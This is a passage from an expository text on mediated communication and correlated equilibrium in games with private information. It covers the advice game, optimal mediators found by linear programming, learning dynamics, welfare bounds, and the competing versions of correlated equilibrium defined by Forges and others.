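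Randomising makes honesty possible because "y" can come after either report. The receiver would do better if "y" never followed a report of A, but it obeys "y" only because the sender might be type A, even though type B is more likely. Type B accepts some risk of z because honesty brings its favourite action, y, two thirds of the time, compared with one third if it lies. The receiver would like to hear "z" more often when the sender is type B, but type B would then lie. If "x" followed a report of A more often, a sender would be too unlikely to be type A when the receiver hears "y", and the receiver would play z instead.

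The sender alone cannot produce this lottery in one round of talk, because type B would not be indifferent between a message that leads to y and one that leads to z. The mediator makes the draw after the sender has reported, when the sender can no longer influence it.

### Whose payoff to maximise

The conditions stay the same if the mediator works for somebody else, but the best rule changes. The sender's average payoff is 1 + (2xA − zA − xB − 2zB)/2. If S stands for this bracket, then

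S + C₂ = 1 − 3zA − zB,

so S is at most 1 and the sender's average is at most 1.5. A mediator can reach this by answering A with x or y at equal odds and B always with y.

| Mediator maximises | After A | After B | Receiver | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Receiver's payoff** | x 2/3, y 1/3 | y 2/3, z 1/3 | 2.5 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| **Sender's average** | x 1/2, y 1/2 | y | 2.25 | 1 | 2 |
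| **Type A's payoff** | x 4/5, y 1/5 | x 2/5, y 2/5, z 1/5 | 2.1 | 8/5 | 6/5 |
| **No communication** | y | y | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The receiver's best mediator lowers type B's payoff from 2 under silence to 4/3, and type B cannot avoid this loss by refusing to report. With the sender's best mediator, type A and the receiver do better than under silence, and nobody does worse.

The receiver's best mediator also maximises the sum of the receiver's payoff and the sender's average payoff, giving 3.83 compared with 3.75 for the sender's best mediator. It remains optimal until the sender's payoff counts one and a half times as much as the receiver's, when the solution jumps to the sender's best mediator. Such jumps are typical of linear programs, whose solutions lie at corners of the feasible set, which here is the set of equilibria.

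The proof for the sender uses only the receiver's obedience, so the sender would gain nothing if the mediator could see the type directly, but the receiver would get 3 instead of 2.5. In other games, the sender may also lose when the mediator has to ask for the type. *The Value of Mediated Communication*, by Salamanca Lugo, sets up the sender's problem as a linear program with truth-telling among its constraints. The standard model of persuasion, by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, leaves out truth-telling by assuming that the sender can commit to reporting honestly.

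The sender's best mediator is not unique either. A mediator could recommend x to the receiver up to a third of the time after B, and raise xA to match, without changing the sender's average. At that limit, type A gets 4/3, type B gets 5/3 and the receiver gets only 2, the same as under silence. Linear programming software returns only one optimal solution, which may well be this one. To be sure of getting the version in the table, one has to solve a second program that fixes the sender's average at 1.5 and maximises the receiver's payoff.

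### Games played in stages

When players move several times, a mediator may hear many reports before giving the next piece of advice, so a table with a row for every possible history of messages would be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm (2022), in *Polynomial-Time Optimal Equilibria with a Mediator in Extensive-Form Games*, showed how to find the best communication equilibrium without such a table. Their method runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game tree, the diagram of every possible course of play.

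The method adds the mediator to the game as an extra player and then reduces the enlarged game in two ways. First, it leaves out cases where two players deviate at once, because equilibrium only requires that no single player can gain by deviating. Second, it lets a deviating player tell only lies that fit their earlier reports and the advice they received, or fall silent, because the mediator can recognise any other message as false and treat it as silence. The reduced game only has to track the true position and one player's false story. If H is the set of positions and Σ is the set of all players' possible sequences of information and moves, there are at most |H||Σ| such pairs, and the linear program for n players has a size of order n|H||Σ|.

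The program then finds the mediator's best strategy among those that make honesty and obedience a best response for each player. Its extra variables record the highest payoff a deviating player can get at each point where that player may have to act. They serve the same purpose as the m's above, except that the highest payoff at one stage now also depends on what the player can do at later stages.

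The method assumes that players never forget what they knew or did, and that they can always tell how many moves have been made and whose turn it is. It uses Nash equilibrium, so the mediator it finds may rely on threats that nobody would want to carry out. It also covers games in which players can prove some of their claims, provided that anyone who can pass for a certain type can also send every other message that type can send. Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont found an example in which this condition fails and a mediator who only asks players for their types cannot produce every possible outcome. In a communication equilibrium anyone can say anything, so the condition always holds.

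The problem is tractable even though finding the best correlated equilibrium of a game in stages is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists for the latter unless P = NP. Zhang and Sandholm attribute the difference to the mediator's memory. They obtain the usual correlated equilibrium for games in stages, the extensive-form correlated equilibrium, from a mediator who advises players move by move but remembers only the exchange with the player they are currently advising. This mediator has fewer strategies, but there is no known compact way to describe them by linear inequalities.

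Zhang and Sandholm tested their program on standard two-player games, using four processor cores and 64 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the highest total payoff under each concept and the time needed to find it. The last column covers what they call full certification, where players can keep silent but cannot lie. The times for correlated equilibria come from an earlier paper, so small differences from those times mean little.

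| Game | Possible endings | Correlated | Communication | Full certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sheriff** | 5,632 | 15.0 in 2.5 seconds | 0.82 in 17 minutes | 15.0 in 1.8 seconds |
| **Ridesharing** | 4,356 | 9.37 in 12.5 minutes | 9.59 in 3 minutes | 9.62 in 0.2 seconds |
| **Ridesharing, larger** | 229,888 | out of memory | out of memory | 10.5 in 2.3 seconds |

A polynomial-time algorithm can still be slow. The program for communication equilibria grows roughly with the square of the game's size, and in practice it was often the slowest to solve. If players cannot lie, the program has far fewer false reports to track and grows almost in proportion to the game's size.

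In the sheriff game, where a smuggler and a sheriff bargain over an inspection, the possibility of lying eliminates nearly all of the gains. The correlated equilibrium in the table avoids this problem because it assumes that the device's advice is based on each player's actual situation. In the ridesharing game, the mediator does better than the correlating device despite the risk of lies, because it can pass one driver's information to another. Payments can also restore gains lost to the possibility of lying. In a smaller version of the sheriff game, Zhang and Sandholm let the mediator pay players after learning whether they had been honest, and the best total, net of the payments, rose from 0.82 to 42.

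### Learning an equilibrium by repeated play

With many players, the game tree is too large even to write down, since it has at least as many branches as there are combinations of actions. An alternative is to have the players, or simulations of them, play the game repeatedly and adjust to their own results.

For games without private information, the theory behind this uses swap regret. A player's swap regret after T rounds is how much they would have gained by consistently replacing each action with some other action, for example by playing "dare" whenever they gave way. If every player's swap regret is small relative to T, the record of past play is close to a correlated equilibrium. In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour gave an efficient learning rule that keeps swap regret this small.

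Fujii (2023), in *Bayes correlated equilibria and no-regret dynamics*, extended the idea to communication equilibria with what he called untruthful swap regret. In each round, a player chooses a lottery over actions for each of their types. Untruthful swap regret is the most the player could have gained in hindsight by having each type use another type's lottery, replace the resulting action with a different one, or both. These changes correspond exactly to a double deviation, where using another type's lottery is equivalent to making a false report.

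Fujii proved that if no player's regret exceeds R after T rounds, the average of the lotteries is a communication equilibrium up to an error of R/T, meaning that no one can gain more than R/T by lying, disobeying or both. A mediator can implement this average without a giant table by picking one of the past rounds at random, looking up the lottery each player used in that round for the type they now report, and drawing that player's recommendation from it.

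In Fujii's learning rule, the player starts each round with a tentative mixture of deviations, such as "as type 1, act like type 2 a third of the time". The player then chooses lotteries that this mixture would leave unchanged, so that deviating would have neither helped nor hurt. After seeing the payoffs, the player shifts weight towards deviations that would have raised their payoff. The rule breaks this task into |Tᵢ|²|Aᵢ| small learning problems, one for each true type, report and recommendation, plus one problem for each true type to decide which report to imitate. The small problems correspond to the extra unknowns m in the linear program.

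The regret after T rounds is at most of the order of

√(T · max{log |Tᵢ|, |Aᵢ| log |Aᵢ|}),

plus a term that does not grow with T. The error R/T therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, and halving it takes about four times as many rounds. The number of types matters only through its logarithm. Fujii also proved that no learning rule can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor, drawing on an earlier result by Shinji Ito for the part that depends on the number of actions.

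Fujii's procedure also requires players to tell each other their lotteries for all of their types in every round, so that each can work out what every action would have earned for every type. They must also know the prior well enough to sample the others' types given their own. These conditions are easy to meet in a computer simulation but hard to meet among competitors in a market. The average of play over all rounds converges, but the lotteries may keep changing from round to round.

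A more serious limitation for anyone looking for the best equilibrium is that the record of play cannot contain any outcome in which one player's action depends on what another player knows, because in each round the players act separately, each knowing only their own type. Fujii calls the remaining outcomes "strategy-representable", meaning that a device could produce them by drawing a complete plan for each player before anyone reports anything. In the advice game, such a device cannot get the receiver to choose anything but y, so Fujii's dynamics would converge to the outcome without communication, which gives the receiver a payoff of 2, while the linear program finds an equilibrium that gives the receiver 2.5.

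Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2024), in *Mediator Interpretation and Faster Learning Algorithms for Linear Correlated Equilibria*, make the same distinction for games in stages. They suggest the name "private communication equilibrium" for one in which the mediator passes no information between players, and learning of this kind reaches only such equilibria. They picture a deviating player as asking a mediator what to do at various points in the game, some of which the player has not reached. In a communication equilibrium the player must ask exactly one question per move. They allow any number, and prove that the resulting deviations are exactly the linear functions of the player's strategy. A player who guards against all these deviations also guards against lying and disobeying.

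Their learning rule has regret of order d²√T over T rounds, where d is the number of sequences of information and moves in the player's decision problem. The computation for each round grows roughly as d to the power 2.37, compared with a bound of about d¹⁰ for the method it improves on. Guarding against every possible deviation appears to be much harder. For decision problems in stages, *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) gives a bound of roughly d to the power 1/ε on the number of rounds needed to reach an average swap regret of ε, so the exponent grows as ε shrinks.

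### How much welfare an equilibrium can lose

A learning procedure may reach any of many equilibria, so it helps to know how bad they can be. The price of anarchy is the total payoff in the worst equilibrium divided by the total that a planner could achieve by knowing every type and dictating every action. The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Both are at most 1, and higher is better.

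In the advice game, the planner would choose x for type A and y for type B, which gives an average total of (5 + 4)/2 = 4.5. Silence gives 3, and the conditions above imply that no communication equilibrium gives less. The price of anarchy is therefore 3/4.5, or about 0.67. The best total in a communication equilibrium is 3.83, so the price of stability is about 0.85.

The usual tool for whole classes of games is a property called smoothness. A game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the players are doing, each has a deviation such that the payoffs they would each get by deviating alone add up to at least λ times the best possible total payoff minus μ times the current total. In equilibrium nobody gains by deviating, so the current total W satisfies W ≥ λ · (best total) − μW, which means W is at least λ/(1 + μ) times the best total.

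Private information complicates this argument because the planner's choice for one player may depend on everybody's types, while a deviating player knows only their own type. Fujii still extended the bound λ/(1 + μ) to the communication equilibria that his dynamics reach, assuming that types are independent and that each player's payoff depends only on their own type and everybody's actions. A similar bound holds for many auction formats, including first-price, second-price and all-pay auctions.

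*The power of mediators*, also by Fujii, gives welfare bounds for games in which players choose among resources and each choice adds less to total welfare the more others have chosen. For example, when volunteers pick tasks, the tenth helper at a task adds less than the second did. A player's type determines their available actions, and each player earns at least what their presence adds to total welfare. If types are independent, every communication equilibrium achieves at least half of the planner's total. The guarantee is the same for these games without private information, where some equilibria achieve only half.

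If types are correlated, the guarantee falls in proportion to 1/√n as the number of players n grows. The planner can exploit the correlation by matching each player's action to all the types, but an equilibrium may not.

The results for the best equilibrium apply to games in which each player earns exactly what they add to welfare. With independent types, the best Bayes-Nash equilibrium always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the planner's total. A mediator can do at least as well, since every Bayes-Nash equilibrium is also a communication equilibrium. But Fujii constructed a game in which even the best communication equilibrium reaches only 80 per cent. A mediator who knew the types could always reach 100 per cent in these games, so the 20 per cent loss arises because the mediator has to ask the players for their types.

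## Choosing among the versions of correlated equilibrium

How well a mediator can do depends on whether they have to ask the players for their types. This question does not arise in Chicken, where the players have no types. When players do have types, the signals may depend on them, so anyone using correlated equilibrium has to specify what the mediator knows about the types and how the mediator learned it. Different specifications lead to different extensions of Aumann's concept, and Forges compared five of them in 1993.

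### Devices that know nothing about the types

The simplest extension leaves Aumann's device as it was. Before play, the device draws a complete plan sᵢ for each player, with one action for each of the player's types, and shows each player their own plan. *The power of mediators* compares such a plan to a manual covering every situation the player might be in. A probability distribution σ over combinations of plans is a *strategic-form correlated equilibrium* if

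Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · σ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) · [uᵢ(sᵢ(tᵢ), s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t) − uᵢ(bᵢ, s₋ᵢ(t₋ᵢ); t)] ≥ 0

for every player i, type tᵢ, plan sᵢ and alternative action bᵢ. The sum runs over the others' types and plans. This is Aumann's own condition, applied to the game in which choosing a whole plan counts as a single action.

The *agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium* treats each type of a player as a separate agent, only one of whom plays. The device still draws complete plans without knowing the types, but each agent sees only its own recommended action. The condition has the same terms as the strategic-form condition, but it must hold for every recommended action aᵢ instead of every plan, and the sum also runs over all plans sᵢ that prescribe aᵢ to type tᵢ. Each agent-normal-form condition is therefore a sum of strategic-form conditions, so any σ that satisfies the strategic-form conditions also satisfies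 the agent-normal-form ones.

The converse fails when the rest of the manual reveals useful information. Suppose that in Chicken the row player is equally likely to be a driver or a bystander. A bystander earns 1 by correctly guessing what the column driver does, and the column driver gets 0 from meeting a bystander. The device draws one of the three cells (6, 6), (2, 7) and (7, 2) with equal probability, as before. In the row player's manual, the driver's line gives the row move from that cell, and the bystander's line gives the column driver's move as the guess. If each agent sees only their own line, nobody can gain by disobeying. The drivers expect 5 each when they meet, and the bystander always guesses correctly. But a driver who could read the whole manual would learn the column driver's move from the bystander's line, and would dare whenever the other was about to give way. The bystander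 would still always guess correctly, but the two drivers' expected total would fall from 10 to 9.

Agent-normal-form equilibrium assumes that a player sees only one line, but according to *The power of mediators*, there is no known realistic scenario in which it is the natural concept. Milchtaich (2014), in *Implementability of Correlated and Communication Equilibrium Outcomes in Incomplete Information Games*, suggests one in which players of different types perceive the same source differently. For example, how much a bidder can work out from public data about an asset may depend on the bidder's experience. The source then works without information about anyone's type, but the concept fits only if a bidder also cannot tell what a bidder of another type would have seen.

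### Mediators who ask and mediators who know

In a communication equilibrium, the mediator learns the types from the players' reports, and the rule q(a | t) must satisfy the truth-telling and obedience inequality for every report t′ᵢ and every rule r for disobeying. The *Bayesian solution*, for a mediator who knows the types or can check them, keeps only the conditions against disobedience:

Σ p(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) · q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t) · [uᵢ(a; t) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ; t)] ≥ 0

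for every type tᵢ, recommendation aᵢ and alternative bᵢ, with the sum running over the others' types and actions.

Writing ⊆ for "lies inside", the outcomes under these definitions are related as follows:

- Bayes-Nash ⊆ strategic-form ⊆ agent-normal-form ⊆ Bayesian solution
- strategic-form ⊆ communication ⊆ Bayesian solution

A mediator can reproduce any strategic-form equilibrium by drawing the manuals, asking players for their types and reading each player the line for the type they reported. Lying does not help, because players could not gain by departing from their manuals even if they had read them in full, and a lie does not change what anyone else hears. A mediator who knows the types can also reproduce any communication equilibrium, by acting as if everyone had reported truthfully. Makris and Renou note that this second result also holds for games played in stages.

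Agent-normal-form and communication equilibria overlap, but neither set contains the other. With the bystander, the outcome in which the drivers expect 5 each is not a communication equilibrium. A driver could claim to be a bystander, hear the column driver's move and respond to it, earning 7 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 16/3 instead of 5. Conversely, some communication equilibria are not agent-normal-form equilibria, because they need a mediator who can pass one player's information to another. Fujii proved that the outcomes in both sets are exactly the strategy-representable communication equilibria, the ones that his learning procedure reaches.

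In Fujii's game, a planner who has to ask for private information loses a fifth of the total. One volunteer has gone to either a big job worth 2 or a trivial job worth almost nothing, with equal probability, and only that volunteer knows which. A second volunteer can cover both of these jobs or go to a third job worth 1. Each job counts once, and each volunteer earns what their presence adds to the total. The total is highest, about 2.5 on average, if the second volunteer covers both jobs when the first is at the trivial one and otherwise takes the third job. But the first volunteer earns something only if the second takes the third job. Wherever the first volunteer is, they would therefore send whichever report made that more likely, so the planner's recommendation cannot depend on the report. The second volunteer then does slightly better by always covering both jobs, and the total is about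 2.

A mediator who knows the types can also do more harm. In the wider class of games where every communication equilibrium achieves at least half of the planner's total if types are independent, Fujii found a Bayesian solution that achieves at most 44.1 per cent of that total.

### The advice game under each version

In the advice game, the receiver still plays y when the device has no information about the sender's type, so strategic-form and agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium both give the same outcome as silence.

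The table shows the range of payoffs under each assumption about the mediator.

| What the mediator knows | Receiver's payoff | Sender's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing about the type** | 2 | 1 |
| **What the sender reports** | 2 to 2.5 | 7/8 to 3/2 |
| **The true type** | 2 to 3 | 1/6 to 3/2 |

Knowing the type raises the receiver's best payoff but not the sender's best average. The rule that achieves 3/2 always assigns type B its favourite action, y, so type B has no reason to lie.

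Truth-telling does affect how badly the sender can do, because the option of lying protects the sender as well as limiting what the receiver can gain. If the mediator knows the type, the most harmful rule that the receiver will obey recommends y with probability 2/3 and z with probability 1/3 against type A, and reverses these probabilities against type B. Type A gets −1/3 and type B gets 2/3, for an average of 1/6. A mediator who relied on reports could not do this, because type B would get 4/3 by claiming to be type A. The most harmful rule then answers a report of A with x half the time and with y and z a quarter of the time each, and answers a report of B with y or z at equal odds. This gives type A 3/4 and type B 1.

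### Advice that reveals nothing about the other players' types

Some players would accept a mediator who uses their information but not one who reveals it to others. Competing firms with trade secrets are an example from Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2016), in *Belief-Invariant and Quantum Equilibria in Games of Incomplete Information*. They call a rule belief-invariant if a player's recommendation never changes what the player believes about the others' types. For a single player, this means that

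Σ q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | tᵢ, t₋ᵢ), summed over a₋ᵢ,

is the same for all t₋ᵢ. Auletta and colleagues require the same of any group of players who pool their recommendations.

A device that knows nothing about the types is always belief-invariant. The converse is false, because a mediator can make use of the types even when its advice reveals nothing about them. In a game that physicists call CHSH, after the initials of its inventors, two players each have a type of 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and each chooses 0 or 1. Both earn 1 if their actions match and nothing if they differ, except that these payoffs are reversed when both types are 1.

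A device that has no information about the types has to fix four actions in advance, one for each type of each player. Three of the four combinations of types require the actions to match, and the fourth requires them to differ. Meeting the first three requirements makes all four actions equal, which violates the fourth. At least one combination in four therefore fails, and the players cannot expect more than 3/4. A mediator who hears the types can toss a coin for one player's action and choose the other's to fit, so both players always get 1. Each player hears 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the other's type, and so learns nothing about it. Neither gains by lying, since both want the same thing.

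In 1994 the economist Kevin Cotter claimed that an agent-normal-form device could produce every belief-invariant equilibrium outcome. Milchtaich used a version of this game to show that this is incorrect. Quantum physics offers an intermediate case, in which players who each measure one of a pair of entangled particles can succeed about 85 per cent of the time without revealing their types to each other or to a mediator.

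### Which version expresses rational play

Correlated equilibrium also has an interpretation without any device. Aumann proved in 1987 that if players have a common prior and each maximises their expected payoff given their beliefs, their actions follow a correlated equilibrium (Forges 2023, *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information*). The signals then stand for whatever the players know.

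In her 1993 paper, Forges tied this account to the agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium. But in the CHSH game, players who act rationally on extra information that doesn't change their beliefs about each other's types can get 1, while no agent-normal-form equilibrium gives more than 3/4. Forges (2006), in *Correlated Equilibrium in Games with Incomplete Information Revisited*, re-examined the definitions because of a mistake in the earlier paper. She named the concept that fits such players the "belief-invariant Bayesian solution", so agent-normal-form equilibrium no longer has to cover every case of this kind.

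If the extra information may also concern the types, rational play can lead to any Bayesian solution, so Milchtaich regards the Bayesian solution as the full extension of Aumann's idea. He also argues for a concept this broad from the way modellers define types. A modeller might merge two types of a player that differ only in what they know about the others. An agent-normal-form equilibrium may no longer be one after the merger, because the player's action can then depend on the others' types in a way that can't be explained by the merged type. Milchtaich had already proved in 2004 that the narrowest extension of pure-strategy equilibrium that such mergers always preserve is a concept much like the Bayesian solution.

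Forges's fifth approach, the *universal Bayesian approach*, does not fix the types at all. It starts from the state of nature θ, which is whatever affects payoffs besides the players' actions. It then builds up everything the players might believe about θ and about each other's actions, what they might believe about each other's beliefs, and so on. Let ω be a complete description of all this, drawn from a common prior, with Iᵢ(ω) standing for what player i knows and αᵢ(ω) for what player i does. Play is rational if

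E[uᵢ(α, θ) | Iᵢ(ω)] ≥ E[uᵢ(bᵢ, α₋ᵢ, θ) | Iᵢ(ω)]

for every player i, every description ω that can occur and every alternative bᵢ, where E denotes an expected value.

Forges showed that the differences between the versions disappear if the model does not fix the players' types. Any Bayesian solution can then be turned into a Bayes-Nash equilibrium by redefining each player's type as their old type together with the recommendation they received. Playing the recommended action is then an equilibrium without a device. All the other versions lie between Bayes-Nash equilibrium and the Bayesian solution, so they allow the same outcomes too. The choice between versions matters only if the modeller has a reason to treat some information as part of the game and the rest as coming from outside, a distinction that Forges and Ray call fragile.

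### Bayes correlated equilibrium

Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris keep the distinction but draw it differently. They separate the decision problem, with its actions, payoffs and states of nature, from the information that players have about the state. In a *Bayes correlated equilibrium*, the mediator knows both the types and the state, and recommends actions by a rule q(a | t, θ) that satisfies

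Σ p(t₋ᵢ, θ | tᵢ) · q(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ | t, θ) · [uᵢ(a; t, θ) − uᵢ(bᵢ, a₋ᵢ; t, θ)] ≥ 0

for every tᵢ, aᵢ and bᵢ, with the sum running over θ and the others' types and actions.

If the players' types together determine everything that matters for payoffs, Bayes correlated equilibrium is the same as the Bayesian solution. Otherwise it is broader, because the mediator in Forges's definition of the Bayesian solution knows only what the players know between them. If the sender left the advice game and nobody knew whether A or B held, the only Bayesian solution would be for the receiver to play y. The Bayes correlated equilibria would still include every outcome in the bottom row of the table above, up to a payoff of 3 for the receiver.

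The mediator here need not exist. The Bayes correlated equilibria are exactly the outcomes that could arise in a Bayes-Nash equilibrium if the players had seen some further information. If an action is best after each signal that leads a player to choose it, it is also best on average over those signals, which gives the obedience condition. Conversely, if a rule satisfies the condition, the recommendations can serve as the further information. Forges and Ray therefore describe the mediator as possibly "metaphoric".

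This makes the concept useful to an outsider who knows the minimum the players know but not what else they may have learned. In the advice game, such an outsider can predict that the sender's average payoff lies between 1/6 and 3/2, whatever the receiver has found out about the type. The prediction is narrower when the players are sure to know more, because a player who knows more must be willing to obey in each of several situations that the condition previously averaged together, as with the player who reads the whole manual. If the receiver is sure to know the type, the only possible outcome is x against type A and z against type B.

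An outsider may also know each player's beliefs fairly well but not know how signals that leave those beliefs unchanged are correlated across players. *Incomplete Information Robustness* (Morris and Ui, 2025) uses belief-invariant Bayes correlated equilibria for this case. Such an equilibrium is robust if every game close to the outsider's model has an equilibrium of the same kind close to the original one. The paper gives a sufficient condition for robustness using a generalised potential function, a single function that summarises all the players' incentives.

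### Players who can prove part of what they know

A mediator who can ask for proof falls between one who must believe whatever players report and one who knows their types. For example, a job applicant may be able to show a diploma, and a firm its audited accounts. Forges and Frédéric Koessler studied communication equilibria with partially verifiable types in 2005. Zhang and Sandholm describe the resulting *certification equilibria*, in which the messages a player can send depend on what the player knows.

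Let M(tᵢ) be the set of types that type tᵢ can claim to be. The truth-telling and obedience inequality needs to hold only for reports t′ᵢ in M(tᵢ). The result is a communication equilibrium if M(tᵢ) contains every type, and a Bayesian solution if M(tᵢ) contains only tᵢ and players cannot avoid reporting. This formulation works under the same condition on messages as Zhang and Sandholm's method.

When a lie becomes impossible, one inequality disappears for every way the player could have disobeyed after telling it. In the game between the firm and the investor, a hopeless firm could claim to be sound, take the money and idle. If sound firms can prove they are sound, a hopeless firm can no longer make this claim, and all four inequalities that involve it disappear. The mediator can then have the investor pay for every sound project and decline every hopeless one.

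When players can prove their types, the outcomes they can achieve depend on which lies this rules out. In the advice game, if type A can prove its type, type B cannot pass for it, and the receiver can get 3. If only type B can prove its type, it can withhold the proof and claim to be type A. The receiver's best payoff then remains 2.5, because the derivation of that limit uses only the condition that type B must not gain by claiming to be type A. The ability to prove their type may also hurt the players who have it. When type A can prove its type, the rule that gives the sender an average of only 1/6 becomes possible, because type B can no longer avoid it by claiming to be type A, and type A would do even worse by claiming to be type B.

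Players who cannot lie may still be able to keep silent. The mediator can often deter this by treating silence as the least favourable report. In the advice game, for example, the receiver could respond to silence with z, the worst action for both types. Silence is harder to deter when the response that is worst for one type is good for another, because the mediator does not know which type is refusing to speak.

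### Players who commit before hearing the advice

In all the versions so far, players can decide whether to obey a recommendation after hearing it. In the "coarse" versions, they must accept or refuse the advice before hearing it. Forges and Ray give an example without types in which both players get 3 in the only correlated equilibrium, but 4 on average if each accepts the device's choice in advance.

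In the advice game, commitment raises the receiver's best payoff from 2.5 to 2.75 when the mediator relies on reports. The mediator recommends x if the sender reports A, and y or z with equal probability if the sender reports B. Type B gets 1 whether it lies or not. A receiver who is told to play y knows that the sender is type B and would rather play z, but has committed to playing y. This mediator must be able to enforce the players' agreement, which the mediator in a communication equilibrium cannot do.

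### Milchtaich's finer classification

Without private information, Milchtaich counts three classes of equilibrium outcome: those that need no randomisation, those for which players randomise independently, and those that need correlation. With types, he finds 14 or 15 classes for devices that receive no reports and 15, 16 or 17 for communication equilibria. He sorts them by six properties that a device's messages may have:

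- The player's own type does not affect the message.
- The message reveals nothing about the player's own type.
- The others' types do not affect the message.
- The message reveals nothing about the others' types.
- The message involves no randomness.
- The players' messages are statistically independent of one another.

In strategic-form equilibrium, no message depends on any player's type, while in agent-normal-form equilibrium, a player's message may depend on their own type but not on the others'. In the CHSH game, the mediator's message to each player depends on the other player's type without revealing it, which shows why the third and fourth properties differ.

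A mediator may also need to inform one type of a player and not another. In one of Milchtaich's examples, two players have identical payoffs, and one type of player 1 must know player 2's type to play its part in the outcome. The other type must not know, because it could then raise its payoff from 1 to 3/2 by deviating. No device that sends both types the same messages can produce this outcome.

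Randomness can be necessary even when the equilibrium outcome is not random. In an example that Milchtaich takes from Dino Gerardi, two informants report to a mediator, who advises a third player. One pair of reports can occur only if an informant lies, but the mediator cannot tell which one did. One of the third player's actions would punish the first informant, and another would punish the second. After receiving this pair, the mediator has to recommend each action with probability 1/2, because any other odds would make lying worthwhile for one of the informants.

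### Matching the version to the situation

For most applications, the less detailed list is enough. The last column gives the most that the receiver can get in the advice game.

| Situation | Version | Receiver's best payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Players see signals from a source that knows nothing about their types | Strategic-form correlated equilibrium | 2 |
| As above, but each type can perceive only the signals meant for it | Agent-normal-form correlated equilibrium | 2 |
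| A mediator uses the players' types, but the advice must not reveal them to others | Belief-invariant equilibrium | 2 |
| A mediator has to ask, and players can say anything | Communication equilibrium | 2.5 |
| A mediator has to ask, and players can prove some claims | Certification equilibrium | 3 if type A can prove its type, 2.5 if only type B can |
| A mediator has to ask, and players accept the advice before hearing it | Coarse communication equilibrium | 2.75 |
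| A mediator already knows the types or can check them | Bayesian solution | 3 |
| An outsider does not know what else the players have learned | Bayes correlated equilibrium | 3 |
| The model specifies states and actions but no fixed types | Universal Bayesian approach | 3 |

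## Testing whether players who also act will report truthfully

Competing firms can both lie to a mediator and disobey it, unlike the players in the advice game. Each firm knows something about its own demand or costs and sets its own price, so it could mislead a mediator to influence its rivals and then charge whatever it liked. This kind of double deviation made every mediator useless in the game between the firm and the investor.

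In *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, Yifan Dai and Anna Merotto work out how general that problem is for a family of games that economists often use to model competition. They were motivated by services that pool data from competing landlords to recommend rents, and by similar services for fuel. Each game has a single Bayes-Nash equilibrium without communication, and a device that receives no reports cannot change it. A mediator who asks for reports is therefore useful only if the game has another communication equilibrium, which Dai and Merotto call informative.

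### A game of prices

There are n players, whose types are independent draws from the same distribution. The types range from a lowest value to a highest value and have mean μ. A player of type t who takes action a, while the others' actions add up to A, gets

(α + φt + ρA − a/2) · a + (β + ψt) · A,

plus a term that depends only on t. The player's best action is a = α + φt + ρA. So φ measures how the type shifts the player's own preferred action, and ρ measures how strongly the player follows the others. Dai and Merotto assume that ρ lies between 0 and 1/(n − 1), so players raise their actions when others do, but not explosively. The term β + ψt is a direct gain or loss from the others' actions.

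Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost C = 4 per unit to make. A firm that charges a while its rival charges b sells D + d − a/2 + b/4 units. Both firms know D, the common part of demand. The demand shock d is the firm's private type, drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. The firm's profit is (a − 4)(D + d − a/2 + b/4), and its best price is D + 2 + d + b/4. In the general notation, α is D + 2, φ is 1, ρ is 1/4, β is −1 and ψ is 0.

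If D = 1 and the firms do not communicate, each expects the other to charge 16/3, or about 5.33, and charges 13/3 + d itself. Its markup over cost ranges from 1/3 for the weakest demand to 7/3 for the strongest.

### What a report is worth

Consider a player of type t who reports t′ and then hears a recommendation. Write Â for what the player now expects the others' actions to add up to. Only this expectation matters, because the payoff is linear in A. Responding to it as well as possible gives

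V(t, Â) = ½(α + φt + ρÂ)² + (β + ψt)Â.

Before the recommendation arrives, the player doesn't know what Â will be, only that it will average Ā(t′). The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, so the expected payoff from reporting t′ is

V(t, Ā(t′)) + ½σ²(t′),

where σ²(t′) is the variance of the recommendations that follow the report t′. An obedient player of type t′ plays α + φt′ + ρÂ, so the recommendations vary exactly as much as ρÂ does.

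Dai and Merotto call the first term the manipulation value of a report. It depends on what the report makes the others do on average. The second term is the information value, which is the gain from learning what the others will do before choosing one's own action.

The many ways in which a liar might disobey cause no difficulty here, because the best response is always to add φ(t − t′) to whatever the mediator recommends. The information value is also the same for every true type. A player is therefore willing to be honest if, for every false report t′,

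V(t, Ā(t)) + ½σ²(t) ≥ V(t, Ā(t′)) + ½σ²(t′).

In effect, the mediator offers a menu on which each report gets the player a certain expected action by the others and a certain amount of information. Information can make up for less favourable behaviour by the others, much as a payment would. But the mediator can provide it only through recommendations that everyone is willing to follow.

### When no mediator can help

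The gain from a small increase in A rises with the player's type at the rate ρφ + ψ. Dai and Merotto's first theorem says that if φ and ρφ + ψ have opposite signs, the only communication equilibrium is the one without communication, whatever the distribution of types. A mediator is therefore useless if the types that prefer higher actions for themselves gain less from higher actions by others. If the signs are not opposite, a mediator can help for at least some distributions.

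The signs conflict when the two firms have private information about their costs instead of their demand. A firm whose unit cost is higher by c charges c/2 more, so its markup falls by c/2. When the rival charges one unit more, the firm sells a quarter of a unit more, and a firm with a smaller markup earns less on that extra quarter. In the general notation, φ is 1/2 and ρφ + ψ is −1/8.

To see why this defeats every mediator, take two types t and t′ and add up their honesty conditions against each other's reports. Both information values appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves

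(ρφ + ψ)(t − t′)(Ā(t) − Ā(t′)) ≥ 0.

With private costs, the first factor is negative, so reporting a higher cost must never raise the rival's expected price. Otherwise, low-cost firms, which gain most from a high rival price, would claim to have high costs.

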